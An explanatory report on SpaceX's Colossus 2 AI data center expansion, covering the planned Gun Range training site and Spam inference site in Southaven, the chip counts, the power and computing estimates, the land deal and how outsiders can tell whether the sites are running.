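# The Colossus 2 expansion: SpaceX's Gun Range and Spam data centers

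## Colossus 2 before the expansion

On 31 October 2026, Elon Musk said that Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI data center campus on the Tennessee-Mississippi border, would gain two more sites, Gun Range and Spam, by the end of the year. Together they are to hold about 420,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026).

The campus was started by xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and whose main product is the chatbot Grok. xAI bought the parent company of the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI effective 2 February 2026. Both acquisition dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which described the company to investors before it sold shares to the public. SpaceX's AI business is now called SpaceXAI, but Musk has said he will rename it SpaceXSI, as DCD reported in *Elon Musk confirms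 TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC*. During 2026 Musk put a new team of rocket engineers in charge of the data centers, and their different approach might slow construction, according to The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*.

These buildings are filled with AI chips, also called GPUs, which carry out the arithmetic behind AI models, many operations at a time. Colossus 2 uses two Nvidia products of the Blackwell generation, the GB200 and the newer GB300. Both combine GPUs with general-purpose processors, but SpaceX's chip counts refer to individual GPUs.

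The chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model and uses tens of thousands of chips on one job. These chips constantly exchange results and must stay synchronized, so they need very fast links and are best placed close together. Inference runs the finished model to answer people's requests. Each request uses only a few chips, so an inference site can operate largely on its own. SpaceX describes the Colossus 2 data centers as parts of a single "coherent" training cluster, meaning that chips in different buildings can train the same model together.

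### How the campus grew

Colossus 1, built in 2024, is a separate site about eight miles from the later Colossus 2 campus. It occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory on Paul Lowry Road in Memphis, according to the data center tracker Cleanview. xAI had it built in 122 days, which is probably the best reason to take a short deadline from Musk seriously. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this as a build from scratch, although the factory was already standing. By September 2025 the site held roughly 200,000 of Nvidia's older H100 and H200 chips and about 30,000 GB200s. SpaceXAI no longer uses the site itself. In May 2026 the rival AI developer Anthropic signed an agreement for all of its capacity, according to *Colossus 1*, by the research group Epoch AI.

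Work on Colossus 2 started on 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse on Tulane Road, in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, and two neighboring plots totaling 100 acres. By 22 August, SemiAnalysis had counted 119 chillers outside it, enough to cool about 200 megawatts (MW) of equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a timeline based on satellite and drone images and company disclosures, puts the first cluster online by 19 October. Epoch inferred that date from an image in which the gas turbines looked connected and the battery facility looked complete. According to SpaceX, the cluster has about 110,000 GB200 chips.

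The campus straddles the state line because of those turbines. Gas turbines had met opposition in Memphis, so xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant just over the border in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues treat the move across the border as deliberate, while Epoch AI says only that faster approval may have been the motive.

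xAI soon located computing, as well as power, across the border in Mississippi. On 30 December 2025 Musk wrote on X that xAI had bought a third building, a count that includes Colossus 1. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) placed it in Southaven, next to the first Colossus 2 warehouse. Nine days later, the Mississippi Governor's Office reported in *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) that xAI was already converting the building and expected to start operations there in February. The building had been a warehouse of the logistics company GXO, and Cleanview puts its floor area at about 810,000 square feet.

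Sources spell this building's name differently. *xAI snaps up Mississippi warehouse for third massive data center*, in The Decoder, reports that xAI had painted "Macrohard", a joke about Microsoft, on the roof of the Tulane Road warehouse, and that Musk announced its successor as "MACROHARDER". The governor's release uses MACROHARDRR throughout, including in its quotation from Musk, so Macrohardrr is the more reliable spelling. SpaceX's share-offering document defines "Macrohard" as a software platform meant to lead to a software company that AI operates by itself, so mentions of Macrohard there may not refer to a building.

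Two further batches of chips arrived in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI links a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s to its image of 6 April and another 220,000 to its estimate for 15 June, bringing the total to 440,000 chips. xAI had built the campus to train Grok, as Strebig (2026) notes in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*, but by then SpaceXAI had begun renting out much of its computing capacity. Epoch lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor as users of Colossus 2.

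Minihard, the last of the three existing buildings, is a new structure, unlike the two warehouses, with four floors and 312,000 square feet. xAI applied for a building permit for the $659 million project in March 2026 and confirmed the plan in July. Construction was under way by June, when Epoch saw a half-finished roof on a "building 3". *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) says that SemiAnalysis told its clients about the new building on 23 June.

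Minihard is in Tennessee, although accounts differ on the state. Baxtel's *xAI* entry for Minihard, in a directory of data centers, gives the address as 5414 Tulane Road, a quarter of a mile from Macrohard and in the same run of street numbers. Knuhtsen and colleagues also place it in Memphis. ServerNews mentions it right after the Southaven warehouse and says only that it is near the state line. The street name alone doesn't settle which state it is in, because Tulane Road continues into Southaven, where the Gun Range plot is number 8425.

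| Building | Location | State | Planned chips | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | 5400 block of Tulane Road, Memphis | Tennessee | 330,000 | October 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate; January 2026 according to ServerNews |
| Macrohardrr | 2400 Stateline Road West, Southaven | Mississippi | 220,000 | Planned for February 2026; probably running by mid-June 2026 |
| Minihard | 5414 Tulane Road, Memphis | Tennessee | 220,000 | Date uncertain; Baxtel lists it as operational |

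The chip numbers are planned figures that ServerNews reported in November. The mid-June date for Macrohardrr is inferred from Epoch's estimate of 440,000 chips, which exceeds the 330,000 planned for Macrohard. If both the estimate and the plan are about right, the remaining chips must have been in Macrohardrr, because Minihard's roof was still incomplete. Baxtel's *xAI* entry for Macrohardrr also lists it as operating but gives no start date.

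The evidence on Minihard conflicts. In August, Epoch expected the third building to be complete only in late February 2027. In November, Knuhtsen and colleagues described a building that took about five months to construct, which suggests that at least the structure was finished well ahead of Epoch's projection. Neither their account nor Baxtel's label shows how many of the 220,000 chips are in place.

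The three older buildings are planned to hold 770,000 chips in total. Gun Range and Spam would add 420,000, bringing the total to 1.19 million, which is consistent with Musk's forecast that Colossus 2 will hold about 1.2 million Blackwell chips at the end of the year. Meeting that forecast would require filling every building, and in mid-June the older ones were still some 330,000 chips short of their planned number.

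### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

The industry usually gives the size of a data center in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. The same building has several different megawatt figures, depending on where one measures the power.

The smallest figure is server power, the electricity used by the servers that hold the AI chips. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as network switches and data storage. Facility power is everything the site consumes, including cooling and the losses in transformers and cables. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A PUE of 1 would mean that all of the site's electricity went to computing equipment.

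Power figures for the first cluster at Colossus 2 vary widely. SpaceX gave approximately 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. Epoch estimates the IT power at 239 MW. At a PUE of 1.2, assumed here only for illustration, the facility would draw about 287 MW (239 × 1.2), more than a third above SpaceX's figure for the same chips.

A generator's nameplate capacity is the maximum output for which its manufacturer rates it. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported seven 35 MW turbines in operation at the Southaven plant, a nameplate capacity of 245 MW. The plant could not count on delivering all of that, because gas turbines lose output in hot weather, any of them may be down for repairs, and a careful operator keeps some in reserve. Comparing nameplate capacity with server power therefore makes the supply look more adequate than it is, since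 nameplate capacity overstates what the plant can reliably deliver and server power understates what the data center needs.

Megawatts are also a poor measure of how much computing a site can do, since newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch instead measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's mix of chips. Epoch puts the 110,000 chips of the first cluster at 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip, and its totals imply the same ratio for the GB300. The older Colossus 1 has almost the same capacity, 276,000 H100-equivalents, but needs 340 MW of IT power to reach it, about 100 MW more than the first cluster at Colossus 2.

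The unit is based on the chips' peak arithmetic speed, so two sites with equal scores can differ considerably in memory, networking and how much of the time the chips are busy.

In these units Epoch's record of the campus looks like this:

| Date | AI chips | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

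Public statements often don't specify whether a figure refers to IT power or facility power. When xAI announced Macrohardrr, Musk said that it would bring the company's training computers to about 2 GW, and the Governor's Office repeated the number as "computing power". Epoch's estimates for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in June 2026 add up to 1,286 MW of IT power. Facility power would be higher, but only an unusually inefficient cooling system would bring it to 2 GW. More likely, Musk was counting chips that had not yet arrived.

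### When a data center is "operational"

A data center opens in stages. Builders finish the shell, connect power and cooling, and install racks of chips. Engineers then link the chips together and get them to run reliably as one system. People can call the site operational at almost any of these stages. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warn in a note to their capacity chart that there is a lag between when a data center becomes operational and when its GPUs do.

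Musk's promise for Gun Range and Spam is a number of chips, so the last sense applies, in which the chips are installed, powered, cooled and doing work. A finished building or a first row of powered-on servers would not fulfill it.

Musk showed the first racks at Macrohard in July 2025. The cooling for the first cluster was in place in August, and according to Epoch, the cluster was running in October. ServerNews dates the data center's start to January 2026, when Musk spoke of a 1 GW launch. An analysis of satellite images found cooling equipment for only about 350 MW at the time, and Epoch estimates IT power that month at 239 MW. Five months later, Epoch's estimate for the campus had risen to 946 MW. Including cooling, the campus was very likely using more than 1 GW in total by then.

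## Where Gun Range and Spam are and what each is for

In his 31 October announcement on X, Musk wrote that he had walked the whole campus around midnight and again that morning, and that Gun Range was "tracking to be operational by end of November and Spam in December" (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

According to Musk, Gun Range is to have about 220,000 GB300 chips for training and Spam about 200,000 for inference. Gun Range is to use 800-gigabit network cards, while Spam needs less than half as much optical fiber. ServerNews, citing the trade publication DCD, also reports the size and history of each plot.

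| | Gun Range | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 220,000 GB300s | About 200,000 GB300s |
| Purpose | Training | Inference |
| Target date | End of November 2026 | December 2026 |
| Area | 22.6 hectares (56 acres) | 21.4 hectares (53 acres) |
| Former use | Police and fire training center | Warehouse for Spam, the canned meat made by Hormel |
| Building work | Two new single-story buildings | Conversion of a single-story warehouse |

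Musk's phrase "tracking to be" is a forecast, and he named no day in December, so Spam is not late until the month is over. Gun Range's date has already passed. Musk was more precise in an earlier post, which gave dates for specific numbers of chips.

### The September schedule

On 25 September, five weeks before he named the sites, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips: 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. He said another 220,000 GB300s would come online the following week, 220,000 more in November and, if things went well, a final 220,000 by the end of December. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026), in *马斯克放话*, calculated a total of about 1.21 million chips.

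Musk's batches correspond to the buildings. The last column below is an inference from comparing those batches with the number of chips ServerNews reports for each building.

| When | Chips added | Running total | Probable location |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place on 25 September | – | 550,000 | Macrohard and Macrohardrr |
| The following week | 220,000 | 770,000 | Minihard |
| November | 220,000 | 990,000 | Gun Range |
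| By the end of December | 220,000 | 1,210,000 | Spam |

The October post mostly added names to a schedule Musk had already published. The only number that changed was Spam's chip count, which fell from 220,000 to about 200,000. With either figure, the campus total rounds to the 1.2 million chips Musk forecast for the end of the year.

Together, the two posts set a fairly strict test: 220,000 chips working in Gun Range by 30 November and 200,000 in Spam by 31 December. The 1.2 million figure also depends on Minihard, whose 220,000 chips were still to come in late September. Three weeks before Musk's count, Strebig listed both Minihard and Macrohardrr as under construction. That is hard to reconcile with 550,000 working chips, unless part of Macrohardrr was running while builders finished the rest.

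The headline of *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) gives a larger total, with the company nearing 1.44 million chips in operation. The 660,000 are the three batches of 220,000. The 1.44 million covers the company's Memphis-area sites and must include Colossus 1, because its 230,000 chips and the 1.21 million planned for Colossus 2 add up to exactly that. Colossus 2 alone would fall 230,000 chips short of that total even if every date held.

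### Gun Range

Gun Range is almost certainly 8425 Tulane Road in Southaven, a 51-acre property directly across from SpaceXAI's power plant on Stanton Road. The city's documents on the property don't seem to use the name, but the city owned the site and trained its police and firefighters there, which fits both the name and ServerNews' description. Knuhtsen and colleagues also place the "newly purchased" Gun Range plot just south of the state line.

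Fifty-one acres is 20.6 hectares, two hectares less than ServerNews reports for Gun Range. One of the city's resolutions for the project combined two parcels of land, so a small neighboring parcel may account for the difference.

SpaceXAI got the land through an affiliate, MZX Tech LLC. In exchange for the 51 acres, the company gave Southaven 69 acres along Swinnea Road and $40 million for new city facilities. The 69 acres surround a 20-acre parcel that the city already owned, according to Desoto County News' *Southaven to relocate police, fire training center in land-swap deal*. The new training center will stand there, south of Stateline Road, according to Desoto County News' *Southaven to Relocate Police and Fire Training Center with $40M Investment*. Mayor Musselwhite called the old center functional but "not ideal".

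Strictly, the deal was a land swap plus a large cash payment, though some accounts call it a purchase, including Hardiman's headline, *SpaceXAI planning data center on land bought from Southaven*. The cash alone was about $780,000 for each acre the company received, not counting the 69 acres it gave up. Alderman Charlie Hoots told Strebig, "They made an offer the city couldn't really refuse."

The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI says its working on training center for Southaven first responders* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company was presenting the money as help for local emergency services. On 1 September, the mayor and aldermen approved the design of a "data storage warehouse" on the Tulane Road land, after the planning commission had unanimously backed the site plans. Hoots cast the only vote against the design, complaining that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished".

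Southaven's zoning rules allow storage warehouses on industrial land and count data storage as a kind of storage, so a data center needs no separate category. Neighboring Olive Branch passed significant restrictions on data centers on 18 August. Its planning director told Strebig that the wording of the rules in Southaven and Memphis is a problem because a data center can have very different needs from an ordinary warehouse.

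Southaven's planning director described the project as a facility of roughly 660,000 square feet. (The 660,000 chips in Morales's headline are a coincidence.) If that area covers both buildings ServerNews mentions, and they are equal in size, each would have 330,000 square feet and 110,000 chips. That split is plausible because SpaceX has used clusters of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 before.

There should be enough room for the chips. The plan allows about 3 square feet of floor per chip, compared with 3.7 at Macrohardrr and 1.4 in the four-story Minihard. Single-story buildings take up more land, but they don't need upper floors strong enough to hold racks this heavy.

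The end-of-November date is more of a stretch. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect Gun Range to take about four months to build, a month less than Minihard. To finish by then, construction would have had to start at the end of July, a month before the city approved the design. If it started at approval, it would finish around New Year. Some groundwork may have started early, since ServerNews reports that MDEQ, the state environmental regulator, accused MZX Tech of beginning construction at three sites before a stormwater permit covered the work. But according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, no data hall was standing at the new sites on 14 September. That left 11 weeks to put up the buildings, fill them and get the chips running. Colossus 1 took more than 17 weeks, even though its factory shell was already built.

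### Spam

Much less is public about Spam. ServerNews places it in Southaven and reports that SpaceXAI will convert an existing warehouse there. Neither ServerNews nor Harress gives a street address, seller, price or purchase date, and no deal comparable to the Gun Range swap has surfaced. It isn't clear whether MZX Tech owns the site.

Harress describes the existing building as a meat manufacturing plant that the data center will eventually replace. ServerNews describes it as a warehouse that stored Spam products and that SpaceXAI will keep and convert. The warehouse is more likely, because ServerNews gives more detail, including the number of floors, and its account matches how xAI made Macrohard and Macrohardrr. The difference would affect the schedule, because workers would have to strip a food factory of its machinery and drains, or demolish it, before installing racks, while a warehouse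 is mostly empty space with loading docks.

Before Musk's post, The Mississippi Independent, the news site Harress writes for, asked SpaceXAI, eight Southaven officials and MDEQ to confirm the plans for Spam. None of them answered. Their silence is weak evidence about whether the project is real, since officials often decline to discuss a company's plans and Musk confirmed this one within days. But it leaves Musk as the source of almost everything known about Spam, whereas his claims about Gun Range can be compared with council votes, a contract and a floor area.

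Southaven's zoning may explain part of the gap. The Gun Range buildings are new and needed design approval, which aldermen discussed and voted on in public. Converting an existing warehouse into what the city regards as another kind of warehouse may involve fewer public steps.

### How many data centers this makes

Headlines about "two more data centers" refer to two sites. Gun Range has two buildings and Spam has one, so the expansion apparently has three buildings.

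Other counts differ for similar reasons. Strebig called the Tulane Road project SpaceXAI's fifth data center in the Memphis area, counting Colossus 1, and its second in Southaven. Hardiman said it would join three others nearby, which leaves out Colossus 1. Harress writes that the "broader Southaven development" is expected to include six data centers and create 100 jobs. Adding Spam to Strebig's five makes six, and the total stays at six if one leaves out Colossus 1 but counts Gun Range as two buildings. Either way, the six include buildings in Memphis, and only three of the sites are in Southaven.

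### Why a training site needs more fiber

Gun Range and Spam are to use the same chip. What separates them is the wiring between the racks.

In Nvidia's standard GB300 rack, copper cables connect 72 GPUs closely enough that they can work almost as one machine. At 72 GPUs per rack, Gun Range would have about 3,060 racks and Spam about 2,780. Data leaving a rack travels through network cards and optical fiber. An 800-gigabit card carries up to 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, roughly a ninth of what each GPU can exchange with the others in its rack.

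Training puts a heavy load on these slower links. Developers split the work in several ways, but a typical large run repeats a cycle like this one:

1. Many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Every group receives a different batch of examples and measures the model's errors on it.
2. Each group calculates its gradients, which are numbers that tell it how to adjust every parameter in the model to reduce those errors.
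3. The groups exchange their gradients across the network and average them.
4. Every group makes the same adjustment to its copy, so that all copies remain identical, and the cycle starts again.

The average isn't ready until the slowest group finishes, and no group can make the adjustment before then. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each chip has to send 50 gigabytes in every cycle. This takes half a second with an 800-gigabit card and a full second with a 400-gigabit card. If the calculation lasts two seconds, the slower card stretches the cycle from 2.5 seconds to 3, and 220,000 chips spend a third of their time waiting. Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending the first results while the chips are still calculating the rest. Even so, slow links waste a good part of the money spent on a training site.

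Distance also matters, though less. Light takes about five microseconds to travel through a kilometer of fiber, and a training run may involve many exchanges in each cycle. To join the single "coherent" cluster SpaceX describes, Gun Range will also need thick bundles of fiber to the older buildings.

Inference requests, by contrast, seldom have to leave the rack, because a large model can often fit in one rack or part of one. A user's question usually arrives as a few kilobytes of text. The chips in the rack exchange data over copper links to compute the answer, then send back a few more kilobytes. A few milliseconds' delay in reaching the user makes little difference.

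The saving in fiber comes mostly from the upper layers of the network. In a big training cluster, three layers of switches connect every chip to every other. Keeping full speed throughout takes about as many links in each layer as there are chips, or about three links per chip in total. An inference site might keep the first layer whole and build the other two at a fifth of that width, which would take 1.4 links per chip (1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 47% as many. SpaceXAI's actual layout may well differ, but a saving of more than half doesn't require an unusual design.

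The builders would still want some networking. Operators often use one group of chips to process a long prompt and another to generate the answer, which means moving gigabytes of intermediate results between them. Very large models may also span several racks.

Less fiber means builders have fewer cables to pull, fewer switches to mount and fewer optical transceivers, the devices at each end of a link that turn electrical signals into light. Workers have to clean and test these connections, and in a training cluster one bad link can hold up a job that spans the building. Engineers at Gun Range therefore have to find faults across the whole network before the site can start training. Spam can open rack by rack, and its finished racks can answer requests while electricians work on the rest.

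Spam also starts with a building, so on these grounds it should be the quicker of the two, but Musk gave it the later date. One possible reason is the September schedule, under which chips were to come into service in batches of 220,000, roughly a month apart, with Spam last. SpaceXAI may also have acquired the warehouse later than the Tulane Road land.

An inference site is also easier to rent out in pieces. ServerNews mentions large rental agreements with Anthropic, Google and the AI company Reflection, but doesn't link any of them to Spam, so it isn't clear whose models will run there. SpaceXAI could also use the site for some training. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts, and producing those attempts is inference. For a single training run across all 200,000 chips, though, SpaceXAI would probably have to install much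 of the fiber it had left out.

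## How much power and computing the two sites would add

SpaceX has announced how many chips Gun Range and Spam will hold, but not how much power they will use. That can be estimated from its share-offering document, which gives both the number of chips already at Colossus 2 and their power use. If filled as planned, the two sites would need about 840 MW for their AI servers and about 960 MW for all their computing equipment. For comparison, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW of IT power in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

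### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI quotes SpaceX describing the second cluster at Colossus 2 as "110,000 GB300 processors and 220 megawatts of compute power". That works out to 2 kilowatts (kW) per processor, compared with 1.9 kW for the first cluster, which uses the older GB200s.

The equipment's specifications support SpaceX's figure of 2 kW per GPU. A standard GB300 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors, according to Nvidia. Lenovo, which sells a version of the rack, lists its design power as 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW, which works out to 1.9 kW per GPU in normal use and 2.2 kW at the peak. *GB300 NVL72*, a page by the Indian computer maker RDP, gives a lower figure of 120 kW per rack, or 1.7 kW per GPU. SpaceX's figure covers the normal load with a little to spare, but would not be enough if every rack peaked at once.

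The power figures also show that SpaceX counts each GPU as one GB300. Nvidia uses the name for a module that joins two GPUs to one general-purpose processor, so a rack could be said to contain either 36 GB300s or 72. If SpaceX were counting modules, Gun Range would have twice as many GPUs. But each module accounts for 3.75 kW of a rack's 135 kW, so 110,000 modules would need about 412 MW, nearly twice what SpaceX reported. Counting single GPUs is also the usual practice in the industry, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

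At 2 kW per chip, Gun Range would need 440 MW of server power and Spam 400 MW.

In its entry for June 2026, Epoch estimated at least 830 MW of server power at Colossus 2 and 946 MW of IT power, a ratio of 1.14. Epoch uses this ratio for every type of chip, basing it on expert advice and an Nvidia reference design for GB200 systems rather than on measurements of the campus. Multiplying the two new sites' server power by 1.14 gives about 960 MW of IT power.

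Spam's true ratio may be a little lower, since it needs less than half as much optical fiber. But even if networking accounted for the whole 14% and Spam needed only half of it, the site's IT power would fall by only 28 MW.

Cooling and electrical losses come on top. Epoch AI assumes that facility power at full load is 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others. Colossus 2 could be toward the upper end, because it relies on air-cooled equipment, which tends to be less efficient than cooling by evaporation. The whole calculation looks like this:

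| Step | Gun Range | Spam | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned chips | 220,000 | 200,000 | 420,000 |
| Server power (2 kW per chip) | 440 MW | 400 MW | 840 MW |
| IT power (server power × 1.14) | 502 MW | 456 MW | 958 MW |
| Facility power (IT power × 1.2 to 1.4) | 602–702 MW | 547–638 MW | 1,149–1,341 MW |

AIgazine gives a rule of thumb of about 300 MW for every 110,000 GB300s, including networking, storage and cooling. By that rule, the two sites would need 1,145 MW, which agrees with the low end of the range.

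The bottom row is the one to compare with a power supply. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), Musk said on 29 November that a new connection to the TVA grid would bring Colossus 2 almost 1 GW, but TVA has not confirmed that figure. That supply would cover the server power of both sites but not their facility power.

All these numbers are for full load. Large AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. The two sites might therefore average between 0.7 and 1.1 GW over a year. SpaceX still has to build the power supply and cooling for the peak.

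### Computing capacity

Gun Range would add about 556,000 H100-equivalents and Spam about 505,000, based on Epoch's ratio of 2.53 per chip. The total of 1.06 million is almost as much as Epoch estimated for the entire campus in June.

The ratio compares the chips' peak speeds in calculations with 8-bit numbers, the format developers use for most large training runs. An H100 can do 1.98 quadrillion such operations per second, and Epoch's ratio implies 5 quadrillion for a GB300. Nvidia lists 720 quadrillion for a rack, or 10 quadrillion per chip, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Chipmakers often include sparsity in their advertised speeds, but training runs seldom use it, so Epoch halves the number.

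Nvidia's page labels the 720 figure as without sparsity, which would double the two sites' estimated computing power. The label is probably a mistake. The same page gives 1,440 quadrillion 4-bit operations with sparsity, and a chip normally does half as many operations when the numbers are twice as long, so 720 quadrillion is the expected figure for 8-bit operations with sparsity.

Measuring Spam's computing power in H100-equivalents may understate it. The GB300's main gain in speed over the GB200 is in 4-bit arithmetic, where Nvidia reports a 1.5-fold improvement without sparsity. Epoch gives both chips the same score because its measure is based on 8-bit speed. Inference often uses numbers with fewer bits than training does, so the GB300s at Spam could be more useful than GB200s would be.

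### Do 770,000 chips fit in the older buildings?

Musk's September schedule called for Macrohard, Macrohardrr and Minihard to have a combined 770,000 working chips by early October. One Chinese report, 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), gives an earlier date for the last 220,000 to come online, the weekend of 26–27 September.

Epoch's update of 27 November reportedly puts the campus at 1,246 MW, which would be IT power, the measure Epoch uses in its rankings. The same conversion shows what 770,000 chips would need:

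- 110,000 GB200s at 1.9 kW need 210 MW of server power.
- 660,000 GB300s at 2 kW need 1,320 MW.
- The total of 1,530 MW, multiplied by 1.14, is 1,744 MW of IT power.

That is 40% more than Epoch's figure. Even using RDP's low rack power for every chip, the requirement would be about 1,460 MW, which is still too much. Running 770,000 chips on 1,246 MW would leave each with 1.4 kW of server power. By Epoch AI's ratio for GB200 servers, the GPU alone takes about 1.3 kW of the usual 2 kW, so hardly any power would remain for the other processors, memory and switches in the rack.

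The smaller count of 550,000 chips that Musk reported on 25 September needs 1,090 MW of server power and 1,243 MW of IT power, which is within 3 MW of Epoch's number. This suggests that Epoch is counting the chips in Macrohard and Macrohardrr and little or nothing in Minihard.

Epoch's estimate doesn't confirm Musk's count of 550,000 chips, because Epoch may have used that count to calculate it. Epoch prefers to work from the number of chips when that number is known, since this is more reliable than estimating power from cooling equipment.

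The count of 770,000 chips could still be right if Epoch's estimate is out of date or too low. On 6 November, six weeks after Musk's count implied about 1,240 MW, Epoch's ranking still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, the estimate for June. Epoch also expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Multiplying 1,246 MW by 1.4 gives 1,744 MW, the power that 770,000 chips would need, so the larger count is at the edge of that range.

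SpaceXAI might also be running the chips below full power. Nvidia advertises a system for managing power and cooling that fits "up to 40% more GPUs" into a site with the same power supply, and 40% more than 550,000 happens to be 770,000. But 40% is Nvidia's best case, and the 2 kW per chip in SpaceX's document is about what the racks need at full load.

Cooling is a bigger obstacle. Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack turns into heat, and about 90% of that heat leaves the GB300 rack in liquid, according to Lenovo. An installed rack may be unusable until equipment outside the building can get rid of that heat. In August, Epoch AI expected the three older buildings to end up with enough permanent cooling for about 1,390 MW, or around 1.5 GW with mobile coolers. Neither is enough for 770,000 chips at full power. SpaceXAI may have added more cooling since then.

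Musk's 1 GW claim in January had a similar gap behind it. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* connects that claim to 550,000 Blackwell chips, but by the conversion used here, the 350 MW of cooling then in place would support only about 150,000. Musk didn't report 550,000 chips in place until late September.

The most likely explanation for the gap is therefore that most of Minihard's 220,000 chips were not yet working when Epoch made its estimate. Some could already have been in the building but not yet connected to power, cooling or the network.

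### How large the campus would be at year's end

If all 1.19 million planned chips were working, they would need 2,370 MW of server power and about 2,700 MW of IT power, and would provide as much computing power as 3 million H100s.

The published forecasts are all lower. Epoch's November update reportedly adds only about 265 MW for each new site, which would bring the campus to 1,776 MW. SemiAnalysis reportedly expects about 2.4 GW by the end of the year. On 6 December, Musk said the campus would roughly double Epoch's 1,246 MW within about 30 days, to about 2.5 GW. The table treats all of these figures as IT power and converts them into chip counts.

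| Forecast | IT power | Chips this could run |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, with both new sites | 1.8 GW | 780,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2.4 GW | 1,060,000 |
| Musk on 6 December | 2.5 GW | 1,100,000 |
| All planned chips | 2.7 GW | 1,190,000 |

Epoch's total is about 925 MW less than all the planned chips would require. Roughly 500 MW of that difference is at the older buildings, about what Minihard would use when full. The other 430 MW or so is at the new sites, where Epoch counts 530 MW instead of 958 MW.

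An allowance of 265 MW per site would power about 116,000 GB300s. That is close to the 110,000 in SpaceX's earlier clusters, and one of the two buildings at Gun Range would probably hold about as many. Epoch may be describing sites that are half full, with more chips to follow. Estimation error alone is a less convincing explanation, because even 1.4 times the allowance is 371 MW, well below what either site would need when full.

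If Epoch's figure is instead the most power the sites will ever have, SpaceXAI would have to install fewer chips than Musk promised or run them at much lower power.

The main uncertainty in SemiAnalysis's 2.4 GW forecast is which power it counts. If it counts IT power, the campus would end the year about 130,000 chips short of its planned 1.19 million. If it counts server power, it would almost exactly match the 2.37 GW that all the planned chips need, and both new sites would open full and on time. If it also includes cooling and losses, and total power is 1.2 times IT power, it would be enough for only 880,000 chips, about 300,000 short of the plan.

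Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in November that Colossus 2 was adding nearly 2 GW in just under a year. Epoch's estimate for January was 239 MW of IT power, so adding nearly 2 GW would bring the campus to about 2.2 GW. That is fairly close to the 2.4 GW forecast but well short of the 2.7 GW that all the planned chips would need.

Musk's latest forecast is hard to reconcile with his own schedule, which called for 990,000 chips to be running by the end of November. Those chips would need about 2,250 MW of IT power. If they had all been running by 6 December, the campus would already have been 80% above Epoch's figure and would have needed only about 250 MW more to reach 2.5 GW. A forecast of doubling makes more sense if most of the chips due since September were still not running. The forecast's 30 days also end around 5 January, a few days after the original deadline.

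Doubling from 1,246 MW in a month would mean starting up around 550,000 chips, or about 250 racks a day. The campus's fastest growth in Epoch's record is 456 MW in the ten weeks to mid-June, an average of 6.5 MW a day. Musk's forecast requires more than 40 MW a day. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because workers may have spent months installing racks that SpaceXAI can start up quickly once power and cooling are ready. Without a large stock of such racks, the campus would have to grow more than six times as fast as it did in the spring.

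## How to tell whether the sites are running

As of 6 December 2026, six days after Gun Range's target date, neither Musk nor SpaceX appears to have announced that the site was running. An announcement alone wouldn't prove that it was. Outsiders can follow early construction from the air, but the last stages, which determine whether the chips are working, happen indoors.

### From a cleared plot to a working cluster

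| Stage | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Cleared land, foundations, roof | Pipes and wiring inside |
| Cooling | Cooling units beside or on top of the building | Whether coolant is flowing |
| Power | Substation, turbines, batteries | How much electricity reaches the chips |
| Racks | Deliveries, sometimes a company photo | How many racks are in place and switched on |
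| Network | Almost nothing | Missing fiber, faulty links |
| Testing | Heat from the cooling units, with a thermal camera | Whether the heat comes from tests or useful work |
| First customer work | Announcements by the company or its customers | How many chips the work uses |

Builders overlap these stages, and one hall may be running while the next has no roof.

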